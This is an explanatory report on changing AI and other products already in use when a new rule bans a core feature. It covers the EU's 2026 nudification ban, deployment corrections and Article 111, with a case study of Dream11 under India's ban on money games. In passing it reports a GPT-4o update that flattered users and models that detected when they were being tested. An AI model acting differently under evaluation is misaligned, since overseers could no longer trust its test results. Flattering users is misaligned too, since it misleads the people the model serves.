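# Changing deployed AI products when a new rule bans a core feature

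## What can be changed in an AI product after release

Legislators, regulators and courts sometimes ban something that an AI product already does, and the company must then change the product while people are using it. On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban on AI "nudification", the making of realistic nude or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives the highest fine as €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. Some of the products affected are small apps that do nothing else, and their makers can close them. Others are general assistants such as Grok, on the social network X, whose makers have to remove this one use and keep the rest. Grok users generated thousands of nude images of people earlier in the year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools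 takes effect* (2026).

A *deployed AI system* is an AI product that people outside the company already use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, starts the post-deployment period when a system goes into "at least partial working operation". A *core feature* accounts for so much of a product's use or revenue that removing it changes what the product is. Nudification is the core feature of a nudification app, but in a general assistant it is a by-product of the ability to edit pictures. A *retrofit* is a change to a product after release so that it meets a rule its designers did not have in mind. EU law divides the duties between the *provider*, the company that puts an AI system on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation or person that uses it professionally.

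### The layers of a product

An AI product consists of parts that different people control, though its user sees a single product. The times here are rough and assume a company that already has the staff and tools it needs.

| Layer | What it holds | Who can change it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Buttons, menus, payment screens | The company that runs the app | Hours |
| Accounts and regions | Who may use the product, and where | The company that runs the app | Hours to block a country, weeks to add age checks |
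| Instructions | Text the model receives along with every request | The model's provider, and the app company for its own text | Hours |
| Filters | Separate programs that check requests or outputs | Whoever runs the model or the app | Hours to tighten, weeks to build |
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training that determine what a model does | Whoever holds the weights | A day to restore an old version, weeks or months for a new one |
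| Training data | The text, images and records behind the model | The company that collected them | Days to delete files, months to retrain |
| Copies in users' hands | Installed apps, devices, downloaded models | The user, unless the maker kept a way to update them | Days to months, and for some copies never |

Engineers can change the interface quickly if they have put a function behind a *feature flag*, a remote setting that turns it on or off without a new release. Blocking a country is about as quick. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disabled ChatGPT there and resumed the service that spring after remedying several of the violations. *Age assurance*, which means checking or estimating whether a user is an adult,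 takes longer because the company has to build or buy the check and then apply it to existing users.

The best public timings for changing a system prompt (the standing instructions to a model) or restoring an earlier model come from a mistake that no regulator had complained about. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout finished on a Friday and that by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it rewrote the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

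The rollback was fast because an acceptable earlier version existed. If a rule bans something that every earlier version can also do, the provider has to make a new version. OpenAI did this with *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. It then ran evaluations, had experts test the model hands-on and tried it on a small share of users. OpenAI had shipped five major updates of this sort in about a year. Building a new base model, the general model on which all the fine-tuning rests, is slower still and takes months, according to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023). Researchers have looked for something in between, such as *unlearning*, which means altering a trained model so that it behaves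 as if it had never seen certain data or learned a certain ability.

Deleting training data does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. To trace the effects of one batch of photographs, a company needs *data lineage*, a record of where each piece of data came from and which systems and models used it.

A provider may be unable to change the model itself after release. Carmakers and phone makers can send an *over-the-air update*, a software change delivered over a network to devices already sold. Nobody can do this for an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download and run, once the files are on someone else's computer. A company that builds its app on another company's model can redesign the screens, rewrite its own instructions to the model and add a filter, but it has to wait for the provider to change the weights.

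### Separate parts and general abilities

How hard it is to remove a banned feature depends mostly on whether the feature is a separate piece of the product's code or an ability of the model. A game's payment flow and a companion app's gallery of ready-made characters are separate pieces of code, so programmers can find them, delete them and check that the rest of the product still runs. The company may lose a lot of revenue, but its engineers can tell when the removal is complete.

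A general image model learns from many pictures how skin, posture, fabric and light go together. It uses the same learning to draw an unclothed body, a swimwear advertisement or an anatomical plate, so there is no separate function for drawing unclothed bodies that a company could delete. The company can remove an "undress" button in an afternoon, but users can still type the request.

Further training does not cleanly remove an ability from a model. O'Brien and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of teaching a model to refuse, steers it away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability behind them, so another prompt may bring the ability out again. Lawmakers do not always require its removal. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the nudification ban, they left providers free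 to develop the technical capability to generate images and aimed the prohibition at the systems that reach the market. A provider can therefore comply with the ability still in the weights if the safeguards around it are good enough.

### Four measures of a retrofit

Retrofits can be compared on four measures. *Engineering effort* is the staff time and computing needed to make the change and keep it working. *Over-removal* is the loss of lawful uses along with the banned one. *Residual violations* are the banned outputs or uses that still occur after the change. *Time taken* runs from the day the company learns of the rule to the day users have the changed product.

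Tightening a filter lets through fewer illegal requests but blocks more lawful ones, and when the banned use is rare, the lawful requests blocked can far outnumber the illegal ones caught. Suppose an image service receives ten million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 asks for something illegal. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the lawful requests will let 50 illegal ones through each day and block about 100,000 lawful ones. The lawful uses affected are often valuable. The EU's legislators named virtual clothes fitting and medical simulation among the uses they did not mean the nudification ban to prohibit.

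Residual violations are also hard to count. Rao and colleagues point out that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, so the same request can produce different results each time. A single test without a violation is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work. If a request gets past them once in a hundred attempts on average, a user who tries it a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Removing a separate part, such as a payment screen, reduces the violations through it to zero.

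The law seldom requires a general model to block all banned material. EU legislators treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A filter that lets some through can therefore comply, but a regulator decides how much is too much.

How long a company has to change its product depends on the *grace period*, the time between a rule's adoption and the day existing products must obey it. Lawmakers can also exempt products that were on the market before the rule applied, which is called *grandfathering*. For its ban on nudification, the EU allowed just under five months, from 8 July to 2 December 2026. At the pace OpenAI reported in 2025, that is enough time for about two new versions of an existing model, but probably not to train and test a new base model. To meet the deadline, companies had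 to rely mainly on the upper layers.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Such rules face a timing problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. One reason is that people arrange their affairs around a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it, which *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes as constituencies accreting around it.

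Some harms of AI products become clear only after release. The EU's general AI law entered into force in August 2024 without a ban on nudification tools. Legislators added one in 2026, citing the widespread use of such tools since they had adopted the original act. Better testing before release would have helped only to a limited extent. Rao and colleagues observe that developers mostly test in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, and that some models have detected when they were being tested. O'Brien and colleagues note that users and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of a model long after its release.

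Collingridge's point about control fits some layers of an AI product much better than others. He took his cases from heavy technology, including nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the warning signs he found there: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A base model has all of these and a system prompt has none, so a single product can have a prompt that is easy to correct and a base model that is nearly as hard to change as a power station.

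Collingridge also defined "control cost" as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and he paid equal attention to how long the remedy takes. These correspond closely to engineering cost and time taken. Over-removal and residual violations have no such obvious match in his scheme. They become prominent with software because a company can withdraw one use of a model while leaving the others running, and in doing so may remove too much or too little.

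Collingridge did not think the dilemma of control was hopeless. He advised decision-makers to keep alternatives open, to manage entrenchment before it set in, and to prefer options with low fixed costs when control costs are unknown. Genus and Stirling report the objection that he separates technology from society too sharply, and they fault him for giving no guidance on who counts as an affected party or how such people could gain real influence. This missing guidance matters less once a ban exists, because legislators have by then decided whose harm counts, but it is still unclear how much of the product has to change.

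### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues gave the first systematic answer for AI. They wrote *Deployment corrections* in September 2023 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, when they could find very little public work on what a developer should do about a dangerous model after release. Borrowing heavily from an earlier appendix by Shevlane and others, they sorted the possible corrections into five groups:

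- restrictions on users, such as blocking some people or admitting only an approved list;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, from output filters to training an ability away;
- restrictions on use, such as a prohibition on high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, which runs from withdrawing the model from the market to destroying it and its data.

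The paper proposes that developers combine these measures. In one of its invented scenarios, a company learns that agents built on its model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company caps prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, finds those responsible and lifts the cap some months later. Both the approved list and the paper's general preference for narrow corrections over shutdown are meant to avoid removing more than necessary. Shutdown becomes harder as other businesses come to depend on a model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had come to depend on either.

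Their framework needs some adjustment for legal bans. They had catastrophic risks in mind, where the company restores the service after the incident ends. A ban usually stays, and the regulator, not the company, sets the date. They also excluded open-source models, for which they called their restrictions "largely unenforceable", and they mention deleting data only as part of decommissioning a model.

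*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) places the same corrections within a layered defence that begins before release, and adds that developers need continuous logging and predefined thresholds for acting. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to take immediate corrective action when they find a risk unacceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The preamble to the nudification ban covers deeper changes to the product than the 2023 list. Its examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, filters, usage restrictions, and ways for people to report abuse and have the provider act on it. Under the preamble, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, including when the release is open source.

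Popchanovska and colleagues made the first large count of how companies and others reportedly respond to AI incidents. They used a language model to extract and classify the responses in 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with each entry based on one news article. Among the 6,893 entries they could classify, between 19.5% and 25.2%, depending on the database, included a corrective or restrictive action. Their scheme separates limits on what a system can do from limits on where or in what setting people may use it, which the 2023 list did not clearly distinguish. As the researchers acknowledge, the count misses much of the retraining and engineering work, because companies mostly keep these fixes internal while newspapers report lawsuits, fines and blocked countries. The count also records what companies announced, without testing whether the banned use stopped.

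## How a ban reaches products already in use

What a company must change depends on exactly what the law forbids. The EU's ban on nudification has one rule for apps made to undress people and another for general systems without safeguards, and the two rules require very different work.

### Four ways to word a ban

Some bans, such as India's 2025 law against online games played for money and the EU clause on nudification apps, depend on a product's purpose. Adding a filter does not make such a product legal, so the company has to remove the function or close. A provider may try to disguise the purpose, but under the AI Act authorities judge it by the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. Renaming an undressing app a photo editor therefore does little to avoid the ban if its adverts still promise to take people's clothes off.

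Other bans prohibit a type of output, and apply only if the provider lacks safeguards against it. They suit general models, which have many harmless uses. The company can keep its product on the market but has to keep improving the safeguards, because users find new ways around them and authorities expect more as the industry's methods improve.

Legislators can also allow a feature but restrict whom a company may offer it to. Chatbot laws in New York and California set limits that depend on the user's age. Most of the work of complying is in the account system, where the company has to find out who its users are.

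A ban on conduct applies to how a system is used, regardless of what its maker intended. Since February 2025, the EU has banned the use of biometric data to sort people by characteristics such as race or political opinion. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission does not apply this ban to sorting that is purely technical and necessary for a commercial service, such as a facial filter that lets shoppers preview a product. Similar face-analysis code can be lawful on a shopping site and unlawful elsewhere. A deployer can comply by stopping the banned use, which requires no engineering. The provider has more to do because the Commission considers it responsible for not releasing a system "reasonably likely" to be used for a prohibited purpose.

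### The two EU prohibitions

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU bans, such as social scoring. The amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two points to the article's first paragraph. Point (ba) covers systems that produce or alter realistic pictures, video or sound depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. The consent must be explicit and specific to that image, so someone who once posed for a nude photograph has not agreed to an AI version. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

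These definitions determine what a filter has to detect. The preamble to the EU law lists the intimate parts. It excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies, nudes that don't depict an identifiable person, and realistic pictures of a partly undressed person whose intimate parts stay covered. The ban therefore doesn't cover a picture that puts a colleague in a bikini, though such a picture may break other laws. It also doesn't cover retouching an existing nude, such as changing the background, as long as the edit exposes no more of the body and doesn't alter any sexual act shown.

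An ordinary nudity detector can find bare skin, but it cannot detect whether the person shown is real or has consented. A company in a hurry will probably block all realistic nudity, which is simple and lawful but also prevents the artistic and consensual uses that legislators deliberately left out of the ban.

A provider breaks the ban by placing a system on the market, or putting it into service, in either of two situations. The first is that the system's purpose is to make such material. The second is that all of these conditions hold: the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or features; users can get it without significant technical modification; and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse.

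One accidental image among millions is hardly a reproducible result. A provider also doesn't seem to be responsible if someone else downloads its open-weight model and retrains it to undress people in images, since that is a significant modification. If that person then offers the retrained model as an app, they become the provider of a system made for the banned purpose.

A company whose app makes sexual images of real people can stay open by obtaining their consent. The legislators expect the provider to distribute the app in a way that lets people reliably collect and prove the consent of the person shown. In practice, the company would have to match the face in each upload to somebody who has agreed. A business that accepts anonymous uploads of anyone's photograph has no way to do this and would have to build one.

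A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material. Generating a nude image by accident does not break it, and an advertising agency doing lawful work does not have to change anything if its image generator turns out to have weak filters. Private individuals are not deployers under the act, so a teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph falls under criminal law instead.

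Where national law provides a defence, point (bb) also makes an exception for police who need the material in an investigation and for testers who check whether a system complies. Otherwise, engineers could hardly test a safeguard against child abuse images without risking the offence themselves.

### How good a safeguard has to be

How the ban applies to general models depends almost entirely on the words "reasonable and adequate", and the articles of the act define neither. The preamble explains adequacy but gives no pass mark or standard test, and its wording is looser than the article's. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble accepts those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 95% of attempts arguably meets the preamble's wording but not the article's. Judges use a preamble to interpret an article, but only the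 article is binding.

Lawyers have begun to fill the gap with their own wording. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, says the safeguards have to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", although the words "proportionate" and "effective" are not in the article.

The test's vagueness has some advantages. A fixed pass mark would go out of date within months, and engineers would do only enough to meet it. The existing test also allows for differences between providers. Authorities can ask a company that runs its model behind a website to track misuse and provide ways of reporting it, which would make little sense to ask of someone who has published the weights. But a company cannot find out before the deadline whether its filter is good enough. The safest response is to keep dated records of every test and correction, because the provider has to be able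 to demonstrate the reduction.

Official guidance would reduce the uncertainty, but the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, do not cover the new prohibitions. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, refers readers to the preamble for clarification of the ban. For the separate duty to mark AI-generated content, which took effect the same day, she lists official guidelines, a code of practice, answers to common questions and three technical studies.

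Companies affected by the EU's first AI bans had an easier start than those affected by the nudification ban, which came when penalties were already in force. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the first bans applied from 2 February 2025, non-binding guidance followed two days later, and penalties began only on 2 August. A company could spend those six months correcting its interpretation of the rules without risking an AI Act fine.

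### Fines and enforcers

Jarovsky explains that the fine for breaching the ban is capped at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. An undressing app with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000. Small mid-caps, the EU's next size class (fewer than 750 staff, and turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million), get the lower figure for marking offences but not for the ban. With a turnover of €100 million, such a firm risks up to €3 million for failing to mark its output and up to €35 million for breaching the ban. The ceiling is therefore lowest for the small companies most likely to have nudification as their whole business.

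Two sets of authorities handle enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole supervision of systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems inside very large online platforms. Grok falls into both categories. The office can demand documents, inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Before it finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings, and any order to comply must allow a reasonable period. A company can also offer commitments, which the office may make binding instead of finding a breach, so the final changes to the largest products may be negotiated.

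National market surveillance authorities handle most of the rest, including small apps that run on another company's model. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* states that member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025 and that the Commission could take legal action against any that did not. Many were late. In June 2026 artificialintelligenceact.eu rated the arrangements clear in nine member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six.

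A week before the ban began, the Greens in the European Parliament reported that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no authority to enforce it (Grüne, 2026). In a letter started by two Green members, 81 members of the Parliament asked the Commission to hold such states to account and to investigate from the first day without waiting for complaints. According to The Brussels Times, Belgium's telecoms regulator will probably get the job, but the law appointing it is still a draft and the Belgian parliament has set no date for a vote. The ban still binds companies in all three countries, because an EU regulation applies directly, but those countries have no office to open a case or to tell a company whether its safeguards are sufficient.

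Even a full set of authorities would struggle to reach many of the worst sites. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found 50 members depicted in such material or associated with it, 46 of them women. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification app beside a person's biography or portrait. Gateway sites generate no images, so it is hard to see how a ban on AI systems would cover them. A deadline for changing existing products would also have little effect on operators who never meant to comply. The paper calls on legislators to extend the rules to gateway sites and to the misuse of open-weight models, because most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites.

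### Article 111 and products already on the market

The AI Act is far more lenient on existing products for duties short of a ban. Its main exemption concerns high-risk systems, meaning those used in fields such as hiring, credit scoring and education, or as safety parts of products such as medical devices. Providers of these systems will have to meet detailed requirements covering areas such as data, documentation and formal assessment. These apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside regulated products. Under Article 111, a system already on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

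The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling identical ones. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The consolidated text of *Article 111* also gives providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to meet the duties for such models.

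The exemption for systems already on the market does not cover prohibited practices. It is expressly subject to Article 5, and Cooley, a law firm, tells clients that the nudification ban has no exemption for such systems. A provider could argue that the ban does not apply to an image generator released in 2024, because the AI Act defines "placing on the market" as making a system available in the EU for the first time. That argument looks weak, because one of the required safeguards is a way to correct misuse that people report, which makes sense only for a product in use. *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on its vote for the amendments, also gives companies until 2 December 2026 "to bring their systems in line".

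Article 111 arguably rewards companies for leaving old systems alone. Suppose two companies sell similar credit-scoring software in 2027. One leaves its design unchanged and keeps selling it without the new duties, while the other rebuilds its product in 2028 and has to meet them all. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, advice from a German law firm that predates the postponement to 2027, recommends that companies protect the exemption by recording the old design before the cut-off, including decision thresholds and training parameters, and then reviewing every planned change, even one that looks minor.

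Companies have reason to be cautious, because it is not yet clear how much they can change a system before it loses the exemption. Cooley describes a safe design as "materially unchanged", while Orrick warns about systems that companies have "substantially modified". SRD Rechtsanwälte says that the test differs from the act's other tests for modified systems, and that adjusting the operating software might end the exemption. If the firm is right, a company could lose the exemption by retraining an old hiring model to make it less biased.

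But a company that rents its model from a larger provider often cannot freeze it, because the provider withdraws old versions on its own schedule. A company with its own model can freeze it, but its product falls behind its competitors' while models improve every few months. Freezing will probably appeal mainly to owners of systems that seldom need updating, such as a bank with an older scoring formula. Any estimate of how many will do it is a guess, because the first cut-off is still a year away.

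The exemption probably gives a stronger reason to hurry. Because it depends on when the first unit is sold, a company planning a launch in early 2028 has much to gain by selling one unit in November 2027, even if the product isn't ready. It can then sell the same type and model under the old rules for years.

A later ban could also end an old high-risk system's exemption. If legislators prohibit one of the system's functions after the cut-off, the provider has to remove it. Removing a large enough function might count as a significant change of design and bring the rest of the system under the high-risk duties. Article 111 has no exception for changes that a new law requires.

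### The grace period for marking AI-generated content

Legislators gave existing products four more months to meet a different duty. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can recognise it as artificial. Systems launched from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, while those already on the market had to comply from 2 December 2026. The duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing, and the marks need only be as robust as is technically feasible.

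The four-month grace period was a compromise. The Commission and the Council had wanted six months and the Parliament three, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duty had been law since August 2024, so companies had more than two years' warning. But the grace period became official only on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline, so a cautious provider had to prepare for August anyway.

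Detailed instructions were also late. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission moves to standardise AI transparency obligations*, the Commission was still taking comments on its draft guidelines until 3 June, two months before the duty began for new systems.

Marking output is easier to add to an existing product than the changes the ban requires. A provider can mark pictures and video after the model generates them, without changing the weights or refusing requests. Text is harder to mark because a short passage has little room for a hidden signal. Makers of general image tools had to comply with both the ban and the marking rule by the same day, and the engineers who work on output filters are likely to add the marks too.

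### How much notice companies get

Recent bans and restrictions have given companies very different amounts of time to change products already in use. OpenAI released a major update about every 73 days in 2025, which is a rough measure of how quickly a well-staffed company can update a model it already has.

| Rule | Notice starts | Applies from | Notice | Time enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, online games for money | August 2025 | August 2025 | Days | Switching the function off |
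| New York, chatbots | 28 October 2026 (signature) | 1 January 2027 | 65 days | New instructions, tighter filters, a bought-in age check |
| China, AI companions | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 96 days | New filters and age checks, and one fine-tuned version |
| EU, nudification, from official publication | 24 July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 131 days | New filters and one fine-tuned version, perhaps two |
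| EU, nudification, from the political deal | 7 May 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 209 days | Nearly three fine-tuned versions |

The date from which to count companies' notice of the EU ban is debatable. Counting from 8 July, when the Parliament and Council signed the regulation, gives 147 days, which is the fair comparison with New York. Companies that followed the negotiations had warning even before the deal. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, but by March 2026 both the Council and the Parliament had added one to their negotiating positions.

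How a company could use the early warning depended on its product. The owner of a nudification app could have started winding it down in March, because every version of the text would have banned it. The maker of a general assistant could have begun building filters, but could not yet decide exactly what they should block. Cuatrecasas notes that the final text sets out the conditions for a breach in more detail than either negotiating position. Training a model on the wrong definition wastes weeks, so the later date is more realistic for any work on the weights.

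The periods are also somewhat related to how hard the work is, whether or not legislators planned it. Indian companies had days to remove paid games, which are separate pieces of code, while companies in the EU had months to restrain an ability spread throughout a model's weights. New York's 65 days are tight for a company that has never asked its users' ages, because it has to choose an age check, buy or build it, and check its existing customers over the new year. If the check is not ready, the company can still meet the deadline by treating every user as a child or by leaving the state, but adults lose lawful features until the check is ready.

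## Switching a feature off: cash prizes in games

The simplest retrofit is to turn off a feature that sits in its own part of the code. The clearest recent example comes from online games in India, although the banned feature did not involve AI. In August 2025 the Indian parliament banned games that people pay to enter in the hope of winning money. Dream11, the country's largest fantasy sports platform, stopped all its paid contests on the morning of 22 August and kept only free ones. In fantasy cricket, players pick a team of real cricketers and score points for how those cricketers perform in matches. The engineering was trivial, so almost all the harm to Dream11 came from losing the revenue and users that depended on cash contests.

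### What the Indian act forbids

*The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025* (India Code, 2025) defines an "online money game" as one that a user plays by paying fees, depositing money or putting up other stakes in the expectation of winning money or some other enrichment. The definition covers games of both skill and chance, so rummy, poker and fantasy cricket all fall under the ban. "Other stakes" include credits, coins and tokens that the player has bought, whatever the operator calls them, so an operator cannot avoid the ban by selling tokens for people to bet.

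The act bans combining payment to play with the expectation of winning something in return, but either one alone can be lawful. A social game may charge a subscription or a single access fee, provided the fee is not a stake, and a free contest can apparently still give prizes. Dream11 offered iPhones in its free contests on the day it closed the paid ones. Registered e-sports may combine entry fees with prize money for performance, as long as nobody bets on the result.

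The act bans anyone from offering or advertising a money game, and bans banks and payment firms from processing payments for one. A first offence of offering a game or processing payments carries up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees (roughly $110,000), or both. Police can arrest suspects without a warrant, and suspects have no automatic right to bail. Managers responsible for that part of the business are personally liable unless they can prove that they did not know about the offence or took all due care to prevent it. The act also covers services run from abroad, which the government can block.

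The ban began on 1 May 2026, though published accounts disagree. Inc42's *Dream11's Gap Year* (2025) gives 1 October 2025, and many people date it from August 2025, when the companies stopped. According to the official text, the president signed the act on 22 August 2025, but the act let the government choose the starting date. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas confirms that the government announced the date on 22 April 2026, together with the detailed rules and a new Online Gaming Authority.

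Dream11 therefore stopped its paid contests 252 days before the ban took effect. If it had kept them open until May and earned at the rate in its 2023 accounts, it would have taken in nearly 40 billion rupees more. It probably could not have done so safely. Companies had a strong reason to comply early because the criminal law set no starting date. The government could have started the ban at any time, and in the end gave nine days' warning. Banks and payment firms also faced prison terms once the ban began, and might have stopped handling deposits well before then.

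### One morning's work

*See you in second innings* (Fazal, 2025) reports that on 22 August Dream11 told its users it was "pausing" all pay-to-play contests and that they could withdraw their balances. The free version stayed available in the same app. A paid contest differs from a free one mainly in its entry fee and prize pool, so the company did not have to change how people picked teams or how the app scored them.

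Deposits and withdrawals need separate switches. Dream11 had to stop taking deposits at once but keep paying withdrawals until its users had emptied their accounts, so part of its payment system had to keep running after the feature closed. The act seems to allow this, because it forbids payments towards a money gaming service, and refunds go to users. An AI company that closes a paid feature will similarly need a way to refund unused credits and subscriptions.

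Dream11's retrofit was close to ideal on the measures used to compare retrofits. It took one morning, removed no lawful function and left no paid contests running in the app. Dream11 also decided not to fight the ban. According to Inc42, most of its large rivals, including Gameskraft and WinZO, lobbied ministries, explored legal remedies or prepared court cases. More than 1,000 people across the industry lost their jobs. Harsh Jain, Dream11's co-founder and chief executive, said that his company would not restructure.

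### The cost of depending on one feature

Fazal reports that paid contests had historically supplied more than 90% of the revenue of Dream Sports, Dream11's parent company. In the financial year to March 2023, the group had operating revenue of 63.8 billion rupees (a little under $800 million) and a net profit of 1.9 billion rupees. Fazal puts Dream11's revenue for the following year at over 96 billion rupees, but Inc42 wrote in December 2025 that the company had not yet disclosed that year's figures, so the 2023 accounts are a safer basis for calculation.

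According to those accounts, the ban removed at least 57 billion rupees of the group's annual revenue and left about 6 billion. Its profit had been only 3% of revenue, so to break even it would have had to cut about nine-tenths of its spending. It gave up its sponsorship of the Indian cricket team, moved into less office space, stopped promotional events and closed an online shop for sports merchandise. Some of these expenses had existed mainly to attract players to the paid contests, so dropping them was easier than it might appear from the figures.

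Dream11 survived on its savings. It indicated that it could last two to three years, and a person who follows the company told Inc42 that most of the $840 million it raised in 2021 was still in the bank. A competitor with the same product and no savings would have had to close, no matter how quickly its engineers turned off the paid contests.

Dream11's managers had seen the danger of relying on one product and had been trying to reduce it since early 2025. But much of what they tried also depended on cash prizes. They launched Dream Play, which offered casual games of skill such as carrom and pool, and the act banned playing those for money too. They paid $50 million for a stake in Cricbuzz, a cricket news site, to draw its readers to fantasy cricket. An AI company that sells several apps built on one contested ability has a similar problem, because a single rule can affect all of them on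 the same day.

| Product | What it offers | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dream11 app | Free fantasy contests and live "watch-alongs" hosted by online creators | Income from advertising only, with small payments planned |
| FanCode | Sports streaming | Expected to supply much of the group's revenue, with launches planned abroad |
| Dream Play | Casual games such as carrom and pool | Converted into an AI tool for analysing padel matches |
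| Dream Money | Investment technology | Announced a day after the ban became law, with few details |

Jain said that one creator's watch-along of an India–South Africa match on the new Dream11 app passed 100,000 views within 15 minutes. But views alone bring in little money, and the company plans to charge fans small sums for "shoutouts", which let them interact with the creator during a match. Inc42 found little evidence that Indian audiences would pay even 3 to 10 rupees for one. If Dream11 charged 10 rupees and kept all the money, it would have to sell about 5.7 billion shoutouts a year to replace its revenue from paid contests, or about 23 for each of its 250 million users, including those who no longer open the app.

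Tax claims on the companies' earlier business would exist without the ban, but they make it look more expensive than it was. Dream Sports reportedly faces claims of more than 280 billion rupees in goods and services tax, over four times its revenue in 2023. Outlook Business puts the retrospective demands on the whole industry at more than 1.5 trillion rupees. The Supreme Court upheld the 28% tax in May 2026, and Games24x7 and Junglee, two large gaming companies, asked it to reconsider. Any estimate of the ban's cost has to exclude these sums, although the ban did take away income that the companies might have used to pay them.

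### Where the players went

Dream11's user count is a poor measure of how many people stayed. It includes everyone who ever registered, and Inc42 reported that nobody outside the company knew how many had kept using the app after August. One gaming founder doubted that fantasy players, whom he described as mostly millennials and older people, would enjoy watch-alongs made for a younger audience.

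Some players may have moved to illegal sites. SahilOnline's *SC to hear pleas challenging new online gaming law* (2026) reports a Supreme Court hearing in August 2026 at which a lawyer for the Centre for Accountability and Systemic Change, a campaign group, said the court and the government had received a list of 2,000 apps running betting and gambling in India despite the law. The group wants stricter enforcement, so a long list helps its case. The number of apps also does not show how many people use them, or how many of those people once played on Dream11. The allegation is still plausible, because the group says the apps present themselves as social games or e-sports, which the act allows.

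The new authority can investigate any game and decide whether it is a money game, but it has to do this one game at a time, while a developer can release another app in days. The act's criminal penalties are for those who offer, advertise or process payments for money games, so players risk little by switching to another app. Dream11 could end violations in its own app but not in the rest of the market.

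### The court challenge

The Supreme Court could still strike down the ban. In August 2026 it agreed to hold a final hearing on the challenges to the act and told the parties to finish their written arguments. One question is whether a complete ban that includes games of skill violates the constitutional right to carry on a trade or business.

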